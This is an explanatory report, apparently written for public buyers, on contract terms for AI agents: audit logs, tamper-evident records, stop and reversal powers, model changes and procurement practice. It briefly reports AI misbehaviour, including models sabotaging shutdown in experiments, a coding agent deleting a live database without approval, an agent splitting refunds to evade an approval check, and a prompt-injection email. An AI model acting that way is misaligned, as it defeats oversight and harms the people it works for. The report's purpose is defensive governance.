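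After excluding the vendor's terms, the department still needs better ones to replace them. If it wants the agent's logs or a warning before the model changes, it should require them in the specification. It could borrow the Australian wording or the clauses from the Society for Computers and Law in the UK, which the Open Contracting Partnership includes in its list of model clauses.

### The largest differences

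The table sets these documents beside the October 2026 version of GSA's AI clause for US federal contracts.

| | Legal force | Coverage of agents | Logs | Notice of model changes | Incident notice | Right to suspend | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Voluntary; binding once in a contract | As AI systems, not by name | Vendor keeps them until the contract ends, then hands them over; live access optional | Updated documents after a substantial modification | No deadline; vendor reports and corrects breaches of the clauses | Stop button, but no term on suspending the contract | Indemnities for intellectual property and data protection; the rest is left to the main agreement |
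| EU AI Act | Law; applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 | Depends on the use | Vendor and buyer each keep those they control for at least six months | Instructions for use list planned changes | Buyer reports serious incidents immediately | Buyer must suspend use if it sees a risk to people | No rules on compensation |
| UK | Guidance is advisory; the order is binding | Guidance covers AI in general | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the core terms and the order |
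| Australian template | Voluntary; binding once signed | As AI systems, not by name | Vendor gives access throughout the contract | Approval needed if the change breaks agreed requirements | Immediate | Buyer can stop the system at any time | Three times the total price by default, with exceptions such as injury and privacy |
| Singapore framework | Voluntary | Written for agents | Buyers should ask for records of tool calls and access | Buyers should set up a process for reviewing changes | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | Left to the contract; the buyer stays accountable |
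| US federal clause | Binding once in a contract | By name | Technical system information is not part of the output | Within seven days, if the change makes the model materially worse | 72 hours, for material violations | Government can suspend use at any time | Contractor's share of removal costs capped at 25% of the order; other losses depend on other terms |

The clauses differ most on liability. Only the Australian template sets a general cap, probably because it is a whole contract, while the EU and US clauses have to fit into other agreements. A European buyer could use the EU schedule for audits and oversight and ask for a cap like Australia's in the main agreement.

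The rules on model changes also lead to different results. Suppose a vendor replaces the model in a benefits agent on 1 March, and the new model rejects more eligible people. An Australian agency that had specified the old model could have refused the change beforehand. A US agency should be told by 8 March, if the contractor realises the new model is materially worse. Under the EU clauses, the buyer would get updated documents, but possibly no new audit if the vendor had planned the change from the start. A company in Singapore that followed the framework would have its own process for reviewing changes, but would need a contract term or its own tests to find out that the vendor had made one.

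A contract that names AI agents doesn't necessarily give the buyer better records of what they do. The US clause expressly covers agents but leaves unclear whether the buyer gets a record of their steps, while the Australian template gives the buyer access to logs of their decisions without ever mentioning agents. Buyers comparing templates should therefore check what each one requires the vendor to record, whether or not it mentions agents.

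## Writing a right to see what the agent did into the contract

Suppose a resident asks the city why it sent them a $450 tax refund they were not owed. The city needs to find out which agent sent the money, on whose authority, what the agent had read, which model and settings it was using, whether anyone approved the payment and what the payment changed. A buyer can use these questions to decide which records the contract should require.

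### A log entry for one wrong payment

In this case the resident owed $450. Their first payment bounced, so they paid again. The agent counted both payments and refunded $450.

| Field | Entry | What the city could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence | 3 March, 10:42:07; run 118, step 6, following step 5 | Whether the agent had tried something else first |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 4.2 | Which agent or employee sent the money |
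| Authority | Revenue officer 14 started the run; limit of $2,000 per refund | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Instruction | "Refund February overpayments" | Whether the agent departed from its instructions |
| Model and settings | Model version of 1 March; approval needed above $500 (vendor's default) | Whether an update or a changed setting contributed |
| Information read | Tax account 20817: $450 paid, marked "reversed"; $450 paid | Whether the city's data were wrong or the agent misread them |
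| Tool and inputs | Payments system, "send refund", $450, account ending 3391 | What the agent asked the payments system to do |
| Approval | None, because the amount was below $500 | Whether a person approved the refund or the software skipped that step |
| Result | Bank reference 77240; resident's balance went from $0 to $450 owed | Whether the money left, and what the city has to reverse |
| Integrity code | A code that links this entry to the previous one | Whether someone altered the entry later |

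The log field that records what the agent read could determine who pays. It shows that the tax account correctly marked the first payment as reversed, so the agent misread it. If the log recorded only that the agent had opened the account, the vendor could suggest that the city added the mark afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between covering an action and making it recoverable. A log that lists a database query but not what was asked or returned covers the query, but an auditor can't reconstruct what happened from it.

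A single missing field can also prevent the city from checking a rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule depends on, the rule is undecidable, meaning an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed it, however many events the log contains. If refunds above $500 need approval, for example, a log of 50,000 refunds with no approval field would not show whether any large refund was approved. An empty field is almost as bad, because it could mean that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record the approval. The sample entry therefore gives "none" and the reason.

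The log should include failed attempts too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting round the check. The refund agent could similarly split a blocked $900 refund into two of $450, and a log of completed payments would show only two ordinary refunds.

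When one agent passes work to another, the city also needs to trace the payment back to the person who started it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log format that records the identities of both agents, the permissions involved, the outcome and a link to the task the request came from. The format has no fields for the model version or the data the agents exchanged, so a buyer would have to add them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a fuller set of fields, close to those in the table, but warns that links between each piece of information and the later steps it influenced take the most resources to record.

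Nian and colleagues believe that most agents now in use could not support this kind of investigation. Part of their evidence is a scan that found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects. The scan is indirect evidence, because insecure software can still keep a detailed log.

### What products record in late 2026

Vendors can base their logs on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity and is writing conventions for AI agents. Software that follows these conventions produces a trace made up of "spans", one for each step, and each span identifies the step that started it. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists recent additions to the conventions, including details of tool calls and rules for MCP, a common way of connecting models to tools.

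The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives their status as "Development". The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Field names still change, so a contract that requires "OpenTelemetry format" should name a version. None of the changes that Greptime lists concerns approvals or a person's authority, so the buyer should specify those fields itself.

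Business products offer several kinds of audit export, which differ in what they contain and what they cost.

| Product | What the buyer can get | On by default? | Plan or price | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's apps and agents: session transcripts | Prompts, responses, tool calls and their results | No | Enterprise plan | Six years by default for sessions on users' machines |
| Claude Cowork: OpenTelemetry export | Events such as prompts, tool use and errors | No | Team and Enterprise plans | As long as the customer stores them |
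| Claude for Government: compliance feed | Sign-ins, role changes and similar events, but no conversations | Yes | Every customer | 30 days |
| Microsoft's own Copilots: audit log | The user, the agent and model versions, and the files accessed | Yes, if the organisation has auditing on | Standard auditing | 180 days by default |
| Other companies' AI apps in Microsoft's audit log | Interactions by users and administrators | No | Pay per record | 180 days |
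| Salesforce Agentforce: trace export (beta) | The steps of one session per request | No | Tracing not charged by use | Sessions started in the past 72 hours |

The defaults matter because a buyer usually can't create a record later. The Compliance API's activity feed contains nothing from before the customer first enabled it, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. For Cowork's OpenTelemetry export, Anthropic warns that "no data flows by default". Microsoft logs its own Copilots automatically but doesn't log other companies' AI apps until the customer agrees to pay for it.

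More expensive plans often have better records. Anthropic requires an Enterprise plan for session transcripts (*Retrieve session transcripts*), and OpenAI offers its compliance logs to Enterprise and Edu customers. Microsoft includes audit logs for agents in its cloud subscription, but advanced usage reports and a map of the organisation's agents need a separate Agent 365 licence, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026). Salesforce, by contrast, no longer charges any customer by use for tracing Agentforce sessions.

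Limits on an export can also make it useless for a particular investigation. Under the conditions in Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, a city that noticed on Friday a problem from Monday could no longer export the session this way. Anthropic cuts each piece of text that a tool returns to 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more, which might remove the word "reversed" from a long tax account.

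The most important gap affects cities that buy an agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model. Anthropic's transcripts cover its own apps, but when a vendor's software calls Claude with an API key, the Compliance API provides no prompts or responses. The vendor has to save them, and the city can ensure that only through the contract.

### Contract terms for logs

*Agentic AI contracts*, a note for customers by the law firm Lander & Rogers, recommends that vendors keep logs of an agent's actions and reasoning for a specified period and give customers access to them, ideally in real time. The sample wording below adds details that the refund case shows are important.

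| Term | Sample wording | Reason for the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Log contents | The Vendor shall record the fields in Schedule 1 for every action the agent takes or attempts, including blocked actions and retries | Completed actions alone can hide an attempt to get round a check |
| Retention | The Vendor shall keep each entry for six years, and until any dispute about the action ends | Many complaints arrive after 180 days |
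| Export format | The Vendor shall export any period in bulk, in a documented machine-readable format, within one working day | Nobody can investigate 4,000 refunds one request at a time |
| Tamper evidence | The Vendor shall link entries by hash and send the Buyer the latest hash every day | The vendor may be a party to the dispute |
| Access after termination | The Vendor shall deliver a full copy within 30 days of termination and keep the original until the Buyer confirms that it can read the copy | A claim may arrive after the city's account has closed |
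| Incident notice | The Vendor shall notify the Buyer within 24 hours of learning of an incorrect or unauthorised action, and preserve the related entries | An agent can make a costly mistake without any security breach |
| Audit rights | The Buyer or its auditor may inspect the logs and rerun recorded cases on the model version that handled them | A rerun can test the vendor's explanation |
| Model changes | The Vendor shall give 14 days' notice before changing the model, instructions, tools or default settings, and shall undo any change it makes without notice | A new tool can change what the agent does as much as a new model can |

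How long to keep records of what the agent did depends on how long people have to sue. In England, for example, that is usually six years for breach of contract. Lander & Rogers suggest controlling changes to an agent's tools and permissions as strictly as changes to a computer network, with a named person giving written approval before the agent gets access to anything new.

The hash in the tamper-evidence clause is a short code that software calculates from an entry's contents. Changing one digit of the entry produces a different code. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. A vendor that controls the whole log could still recalculate every later hash, so the clause requires it to send one to the city each day. A rewritten log would not match the hashes the city already holds. A digital signature also lets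 outsiders verify the entries without relying on the vendor's system. Neither method shows that an entry was accurate when the software wrote it.

Vendors can't easily object that such records would slow the agent down. Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-linked record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. That figure does not include the cost of storing the records for six years.

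The contract also needs a remedy for missing entries. If the March entry had disappeared, the city could easily prove that the vendor had broken its promise to keep it, but would struggle to prove what the loss had cost. The contract could require a vendor that cannot produce an entry to prove that the agent worked as promised. Vendors may be more willing to accept this than a general promise to pay for the agent's mistakes. Lander & Rogers expect vendors to accept liability mainly for duties they can control, such as testing and monitoring, and vendors can also control whether they keep a log.

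If several companies' agents work together, the contract should also name who keeps their records consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. If the city connected the refund agent to a bank's agent without deciding who would operate that layer, the two companies might keep good logs that nobody could match to each other.

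### A record of complaints and corrections

An action log shows what the agent did to one resident, but not whether the vendor corrected the fault after people complained. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger" to record this. Each complaint or suggestion from the public gets a permanent entry, with the terms on which the person agreed to its use and any payment they receive. The developer links the entry to the change it made in response, and to a test that anyone with access can repeat on later versions. The resident's reversed payment would become such a test, and the agent would fail it if an update brought the fault back.

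Mushkani also provides a template clause that requires the supplier to export the ledger with every release and treats failure to do so as a "material non-conformance". The ledger can record a community representative's request to pause part of a system, but the buyer would need the technical or contractual power to carry out the pause.

The proposal is untested in a working public service. Mushkani compared it with the documents of four urban-planning projects in which residents had helped to develop AI. Three partly documented which contributions had led to which changes, and one did not document this at all. Mushkani co-wrote papers on at least three of the projects, so the sample is hardly independent, but the results suggest that even projects built around public participation fail to keep a full record of what it achieved. A city buying a refund agent could get much of the benefit from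 a simple list of complaints with a repeatable test for each.

### Testing the log before paying

A vendor can agree to every term in the table and still supply a log that nobody can use. Before it pays, the city can test the log by staging an incident and asking someone to investigate it. Mushkani suggests judging the ledger in a similar way, by whether an independent reviewer can reconstruct what happened within a limited time.

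1. A tester at the city sets up copies of the tax database and the payments system with invented residents, and the agent processes 500 refunds.
2. During the run, the tester uses a second administrator's login to raise the approval threshold from $500 to $1,000. The tester also changes one resident's balance so that the agent sends a $600 refund, then restores the correct balance an hour later.
3. A colleague who knows none of this receives the complaint, the exported log and the product's documentation. The colleague has four hours and no help from the vendor.
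4. The colleague must explain which agent acted and for whom, what it read, which model and settings it used, who changed the threshold, whether anyone approved the refund and what the city has to reverse. Each answer must cite a log entry.
5. The tester alters one entry in a copy of the log and checks that the verification software detects it.

The false balance is the hardest part of the test. An investigator who looked at the database afterwards would find the correct balance and blame the agent. Only a log of what the agent read at the time would show that the data had been wrong. If the agent doesn't send the refund, the tester has to stage another error, because the test is meant to check the log rather than the agent's judgement.

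The city could hold back 20% of the first year's fee, or $48,000 of $240,000, until the colleague's answers match the tester's notes. If they don't match, the vendor can improve the log and try again with a different incident. Lander & Rogers recommend that acceptance also depend on "negative testing", which checks that the agent refuses certain commands. The tester could tell the agent to delete tax records, then check that it refuses and that the log shows the refusal.

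A small city buying a standard product probably can't withhold part of the fee, but it can run the test during a free trial. Cities that use the same product could share the work, although each would need to check its own settings. A test at the start can't prove that the vendor will still have an entry five years later, so the city should also ask for an old entry every year.

### Reasons, secrets and other people's data

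Buyers often want the agent's reasons as well as its actions. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. But every transcript Anthropic provides omits the model's thinking and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A vendor that built its agent on Claude should be careful about promising to supply reasoning, though it can still log its own instructions to the model.

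Even when a buyer can read a model's explanation, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups. Lander & Rogers report that the agent "confessed" to breaking its rules and acting without approval. Such a confession is text that a model generates after the event. The company could check its logs to see whether anyone had approved the deletion, but the agent's stated motive might be only a plausible story.

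Rerunning the case gives better evidence of why the agent acted than the model's own explanation does. The city could give the agent the resident's account 100 times as it was and 100 times with the reversed payment removed. If the agent wrongly issued a refund in 30 of the first runs and none of the second, the reversed payment would be the likely cause. The city would need the model version that handled the case, which the developer may have retired. The vendor can't promise access for longer than the developer offers it, so before signing, the city should ask when that access will end.

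Vendors may also refuse access to logs because the logs contain other customers' data. That justifies keeping the city out of a shared database, but not withholding the city's own entries, which the vendor can label and export separately. A fault that involves two customers is harder to handle. Nian and colleagues cite research in which an agent serving several users applied one user's stored information to another, though no one had attacked it. If another city's rules had affected the refund, an independent auditor could inspect both sets of records and report only the cause.

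The city also has to protect its residents' privacy. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in transcripts, so a log that helps investigate one leak could cause another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting selected fields and restricting who can open them and for what purpose. This is usually better than deleting them, because an auditor may need the account number to establish who received the money.

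Some buyers pay for "zero data retention", a promise that the developer won't store what they send to the model. Anthropic excludes sessions covered by this promise from its transcripts, and its system returns the same "not found" message for them as for sessions that never existed. A buyer that wants both privacy and a record has to keep the record itself or have the vendor keep it. The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but only from the party that controls the logs, so the buyer should settle in advance who will hold the prompts.

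If the vendor saves everything it sends to the model and everything it gets back, the city can investigate most errors without logs from the model's developer, which is not a party to the contract. The city should also compare the agent's log with records from systems the agent doesn't control. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic warns that a transcript shows what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". A bank statement would show whether the $450 left the city's account, even if the agent's log was wrong.

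Approvals are harder to document, because a record that someone clicked "approve" doesn't show that they checked anything, as Farrag and Saber found with coding agents. The log can record what the approver had on screen and for how long. An officer who approved a refund after two seconds without opening the tax account almost certainly didn't check it, but having the account open for a minute doesn't prove that they read it. The city could ask approvers to enter the balance they relied on, which is harder to do without looking, but staff who handle hundreds of refunds a day would soon copy the figure from the agent's request.

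## Writing a right to stop, limit and undo the agent's actions into the contract

If the city's agent starts sending wrong refunds on a Saturday, someone has to stop it that day to prevent most of them, because a good log only helps staff explain the errors afterward. The city therefore needs a control that stops the agent within minutes and a contract that lets the city use it.

GSA's clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a violation. An agent that takes 30 actions a minute takes 300 in ten minutes and 129,600 in 72 hours. California sets a longer deadline in another case, giving AI providers 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer that has removed a system's ability to label its output, as Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*. Suppose each refund takes six actions and the agent runs without a break, sending five refunds a minute. If 8% are wrong and the wrong ones average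 $450, the city sends out $1,800 in error in ten minutes and $777,600 in 72 hours. A notice period helps the city get answers from the vendor, but the agent keeps sending money until software blocks it.

Buyers can't count on the law to give them a way to stop an agent. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make it stoppable. Older technology contracts often don't provide one either. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that customers without explicit rights may be unable to suspend or override an agent in real time.

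### Five powers and who holds them

A right to "stop the agent" could mean any of five powers, and the city controls only some of them.

| Power | Who holds the control | What someone must build | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a running task | The vendor, unless its product gives the city a button | A stop that works outside the model and leaves no refund half finished | The Buyer may suspend the agent at any time and for any reason, and the Vendor shall ensure that it halts within two minutes |
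| Withdraw credentials | The city for its own systems, the vendor for the rest | A separate login for the agent, which each system checks at every action | The agent shall use only credentials that the Buyer can revoke, and shall not copy them or create others |
| Cap what the agent may spend or change | The city or its bank | Running totals that the payments system enforces | The agent shall not send more than $100,000 or change more than 500 accounts a day |
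| Reverse completed actions | Whoever runs the system the agent changed | Saved earlier states and a tested way to undo each type of action | The Vendor shall supply a way to undo every action in Schedule 2, and help the Buyer use it within one working day |
| Hold or restore a model version | The model developer, and the vendor within the developer's limits | Numbered versions, saved settings and a set of test cases | The Vendor shall not change the model version until the Buyer accepts the new one, and shall restore the old one on request while the developer offers it |

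A pause has to work even if the model ignores it. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions to allow it. The tests were artificial and don't show how often this happens at work, but they are a good reason not to rely on telling the agent to stop. The stop should be built into the software that turns the model's text into payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends the same design, with milder options such as slowing or isolating the agent. Buyers should still test the stop, because Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none stopped them as fully as its controls imply.

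Withdrawing credentials is often the city's best option because the city controls which ones its payments system accepts, wherever the agent runs, and needs nobody's help to revoke them. But if the agent shares an employee's login, the city has to lock out the employee too. Credentials that expire every ten minutes unless the city renews them would add some protection, since an agent that never received the stop order could take only about 300 more actions before they expired.

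A cap limits how much is lost before anyone notices a problem. It complements approval gates, because a thousand small refunds can each fall below the approval threshold. If the agent normally sends 200 refunds of $450 on a working day, it pays out $90,000, so a daily cap of $100,000 leaves some room. Over the 72 hours in the example, the cap would cut wrong refunds from $777,600 to about $24,000.

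Reversal takes the most preparation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes it as returning the agent to a saved checkpoint and running a compensating action for each action it has taken since. Restoring a tax record is easy if someone saved the old one. A refund is harder to recover once the resident has spent it, and software cannot make people forget a message they have read. Perez suggests delaying the irreversible step for selected actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the city held every refund for a day, it could cancel the wrong ones it found in time, but every resident owed a refund would have to wait.

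The Singapore Consensus assigns the job of reversing an agent's actions to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. Sharing the job is risky unless a contract divides the work. The city should also ask how long a reversal takes. According to Perez, Microsoft's internal standard for its own AI requires developers to state how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint.

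### What a stop can miss

Suppose an officer presses stop, the agent's program closes and the city revokes its login. By then the agent may have:

- asked a second agent to process part of the list
- scheduled a batch of refunds for midnight
- passed a copy of its credentials to another program
- sent payments that the bank has already accepted.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that an agent has been stopped are misleading. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that one system received the request. Revoking a credential doesn't necessarily revoke others that the agent obtained with it, and a queued job may never check the credential again. The paper proposes a "fence" at each system that can produce an effect, so that a payments system, for example, would itself refuse any action that depends on the withdrawn authority.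 In the paper's tests, a scheduled action still went through when the agent was only cancelled, and also when its authority was retired without a fence. Retiring the authority and using a fence blocked the action. The tests involved no outside providers, so they support the design but don't show that a bank or a cloud company would implement it.

Stopping an agent entirely can also interrupt work that should continue. If the second agent also works for the parks department, shutting it down would interrupt work unrelated to refunds. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only the tasks for which it has separate authority that is still valid. The city therefore needs a record of who authorised each task.

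*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing a "legal kill switch" into the contract. When the city revokes a credential, the switch would also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This would work without the agent's cooperation but would not recover money already sent. The bank or any other recipient would have to check for revocations, because a copied credential keeps working until the recipient learns it has been revoked. The city can promise these checks for its own systems but would need other organisations' agreement for theirs.

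### A stop drill

The city can find most of these gaps by rehearsing a stop on copies of its databases and payments system. The tester gives the main agent a long list of refunds, has it hand some to a second agent, and schedules a batch for an hour later. A manager then orders the duty officer to stop everything, at a time the staff don't know in advance. An observer reads the time of each refund from the payments system's records, because the agent's control panel may be wrong.

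In the example below, the main agent takes 20 actions a minute and its helper takes ten.

| Time | Event | Actions since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The manager orders a stop | 0 |
| 14:04 | The officer finds and presses the button; the main agent halts and the screen shows "stopped" | 120 |
| 14:07 | The payments system starts refusing the helper's requests | 150 |
| 15:00 | The scheduled batch tries to run and the payments system refuses it | 150 |

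The stop took seven minutes, not the four shown on the control panel, and the agent carried out 30 actions after the screen showed "stopped". Most of the delay came from the officer looking for the button, which training can fix more cheaply than new software.

Zhu and Wang's system reports that the authority has ended, that it is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. A drill can use the same three outcomes. If the vendor can't show whether another company's queue is empty, the city should record "cannot tell" and treat the drill as failed. An hour without activity is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because the next batch may be scheduled for midnight.

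The tester should also try to stop the agent without permission. In a case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. The drill should end with a restart, so that the city knows who may authorise a restart and what they must check first. The drill is worth repeating at night, when fewer people are on duty, and after any change to the agent's tools.

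### Clauses that lawyers propose

Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes three clauses for agents that go beyond the usual service credits. One is a "kill-switch" right, which lets the customer suspend the agent immediately if it behaves unpredictably or creates a compliance risk, "even if the vendor disagrees". US federal agencies have an even broader right under GSA's clause. The parties could argue about whether an agent "behaves unpredictably" just when the city needs to stop it, so the city should ask for a right to suspend for any reason and leave any argument about fees for later. A vendor might reasonably worry that the city would suspend the agent to save money, so the contract could require the city to keep paying fees during a suspension unless the vendor caused the problem.

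"Shadow mode" is a trial in which the agent works alongside the existing process without affecting it. The software would record the refunds the agent proposed without sending any money, while staff decided the same cases as usual. In a trial of 500 refunds, an agent with an 8% error rate would make about 40 mistakes, compared with about five for an agent that met a 1% target. Ward and Smith's *Contract Architecture* recommends separate terms and risk allocations for pilot and production use. The city could go further by withholding live credentials until it has accepted the trial's results in writing, and by requiring a new trial after each change of model. However, shadow mode can't test the stop, because the agent takes no real actions during the trial.

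The third clause, a "retraining window", requires the vendor to update or retrain the model by a deadline once someone finds a material problem. The agent should stay suspended or in shadow mode until then, because an agent left running at 30 actions a minute would take almost 1.3 million more in a 30-day window. A vendor that rents its model from a developer may be unable to retrain it. The clause should therefore let the vendor fix the problem another way, such as by changing the model's instructions or the checks around it, as long as the result passes the city's tests.

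These clauses help only once someone notices that the agent has gone wrong. Lander & Rogers recommend requiring the vendor to monitor and test the agent's behaviour throughout the contract. Morgan Lewis adds that the vendor may have to pause an agent whose behaviour has drifted, even if the agent still counts as "available" under ordinary service targets.

### When the vendor stops the agent or retires its model

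Vendors also keep the right to suspend service, which can leave a buyer without an agent it depends on. The June 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows suspension for reasons that include a material increase in costs and a supplier cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension, including lost data.

Suspensions can also be mistakes. In April 2026 a company with more than 60 accounts lost access to Claude and complained that it could appeal only through a Google form. Access later returned, and the suspension had apparently been a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. A government can also force a developer to suspend access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't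 sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July.

A developer must be able to act quickly against misuse or obey a government order, so the city is unlikely to negotiate these rights away. The city can ask its own vendor to pass on any warning at once, deliver a list of unfinished refunds and stop charging fees. Faegre Drinker suggests reducing service targets when tools become unavailable for reasons outside either party's control. That is fair to the vendor, but residents would still wait for their refunds, and the city would need enough trained staff to process the urgent ones by hand.

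Model retirement is slower and more predictable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, but says dates may differ on cloud platforms. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* normally gives users of its hosting platform 14 days' notice, though commercial models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI may follow different rules. An existing agent can still stop working abruptly when its model is retired. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation software that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

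Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, but it still retires models from service, so customers can't count on continued access. *Deprecation commitments* explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. A vendor therefore can't honestly promise to keep one version available throughout a three-year contract unless it runs the model itself. But it can promise to forward a retirement notice within a day and supply the replacement early enough for a shadow trial. If the replacement fails the city's tests, the city should be able to end the contract and recover any prepaid fees.

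### Checking limits before an action runs

A stop takes effect after something has gone wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes checking every action beforehand. The parties write their limits in a formal language and add a model of what each tool might do. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents the contract covers and is the agent's only route to the outside world. For each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call will respect the limits. A small program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails.

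The agent must prove that every state a call could lead to, given its input, respects the contract. The proof must cover every compliant present state that fits what the agent can see, and allow for changes while the Airlock checks the proof. The agent must also prove that the call could lead to at least one state, because otherwise a call with no modelled effects would pass automatically.

Suppose the refund agent has a daily limit of $100,000 and today's total is known only to be between $99,000 and $99,500. The agent can prove that a $450 refund is safe, because the total can't exceed $99,950. A $600 refund might also be safe, but the agent can't prove it, so the Airlock would refuse that call.

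The paper's example is a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family with a budget of €2,000. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays commission, but the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel lacks the required rating. A malicious email then tells the agent to send a passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. Neither call has a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack. When the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases the agency's fee without asking the family.

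Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold throughout execution even if the agent is malicious, and they provide a version of the proofs that a computer can check. The result depends on the assumptions that the models cover what the tools can do, that outside services behave as promised, and that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock. They also suggest recording who answers for each assumption and what happens if it fails, so the contract still has to allocate responsibility. The parties must also write the right limits. A contract that required a flight and a hotel without requiring matching dates could produce a compliant but useless trip.

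The city could adopt a rule that no refund may exceed a resident's payments, excluding reversed ones, minus what they owed. The agent could not have proved that the wrong $450 refund met this rule, because the resident had not overpaid. But the proof could have succeeded if the database had been wrong. For a rule this simple, an ordinary check in the payments system would do the same job at lower cost. Proofs would be more useful for limits that depend on hidden information or many possible outcomes. The paper leaves open whether agents can find such proofs quickly and cheaply enough for everyday work.

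### Blame for not pressing the button

A cautious lawyer might advise the city not to ask for a stop button, because if the city can halt the agent at any time, the vendor can argue that the city is at fault for every refund the agent sent after the first sign of trouble. Perez notes that legal scholars call a person in this position a "liability sponge", a term close to Elish's "moral crumple zone".

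A city would not escape much responsibility by refusing a stop button, because it could still revoke the agent's login to the payments system, and a court might ask why it hadn't. The EU AI Act would also still require a buyer to suspend a high-risk system that endangers people, and a city without a good way to stop the system would be worse at doing so.

The objection is correct that people may not use a stop button even when they have one. In February 2026 a man became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Trained professionals hesitate too. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of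 unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon all of them.

A fairer rule would make the city's duty depend on what it knew and whom it had agreed to keep on duty. Suppose the vendor's monitoring shows a jump in errors at 2 a.m. on Saturday, but the vendor doesn't tell the city until 9 a.m. on Monday. In those 55 hours, the agent sends $594,000 in wrong refunds. The vendor should bear that loss, because it had the information and could have paused the agent. If the city then does nothing until noon, it should answer for the further $32,400 in wrong refunds, minus those sent in the few minutes a reasonable officer would need to react.

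The vendor could object that this rewards a city for leaving nobody on duty, so the contract can set the hours when a trained officer must be available and the alerts that officer must receive. Outside those hours, the payments system should refuse the agent's refunds unless the vendor has agreed to watch the agent. An automatic pause can help when nobody is watching, for example by halting the agent when refunds in an hour reach three times the usual number and then calling the officer. The contract should also protect an officer who stops the agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong, because someone who expects blame for a false alarm will wait too long.

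## Which buyers obtain these terms and whether they can enforce them

A city can draft good clauses on logs and stop buttons, but the vendor has to agree to them. Many public buyers never ask for such clauses because they get AI without negotiating.

### Purchases that skip the contract

Some of the most detailed evidence on how public bodies buy AI comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2024), which is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers started with their own contacts and asked for introductions, which skewed the sample towards large cities. Smaller cities may well be in a weaker position. The interviews covered AI of all kinds, including chatbots and gunshot detectors, and took place before most of today's agents went on sale.

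In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract with the winner. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often get AI outside this process, when staff use free tools, accept donated software or buy cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. When a city gets AI in these ways, it gets the vendor's standard terms.

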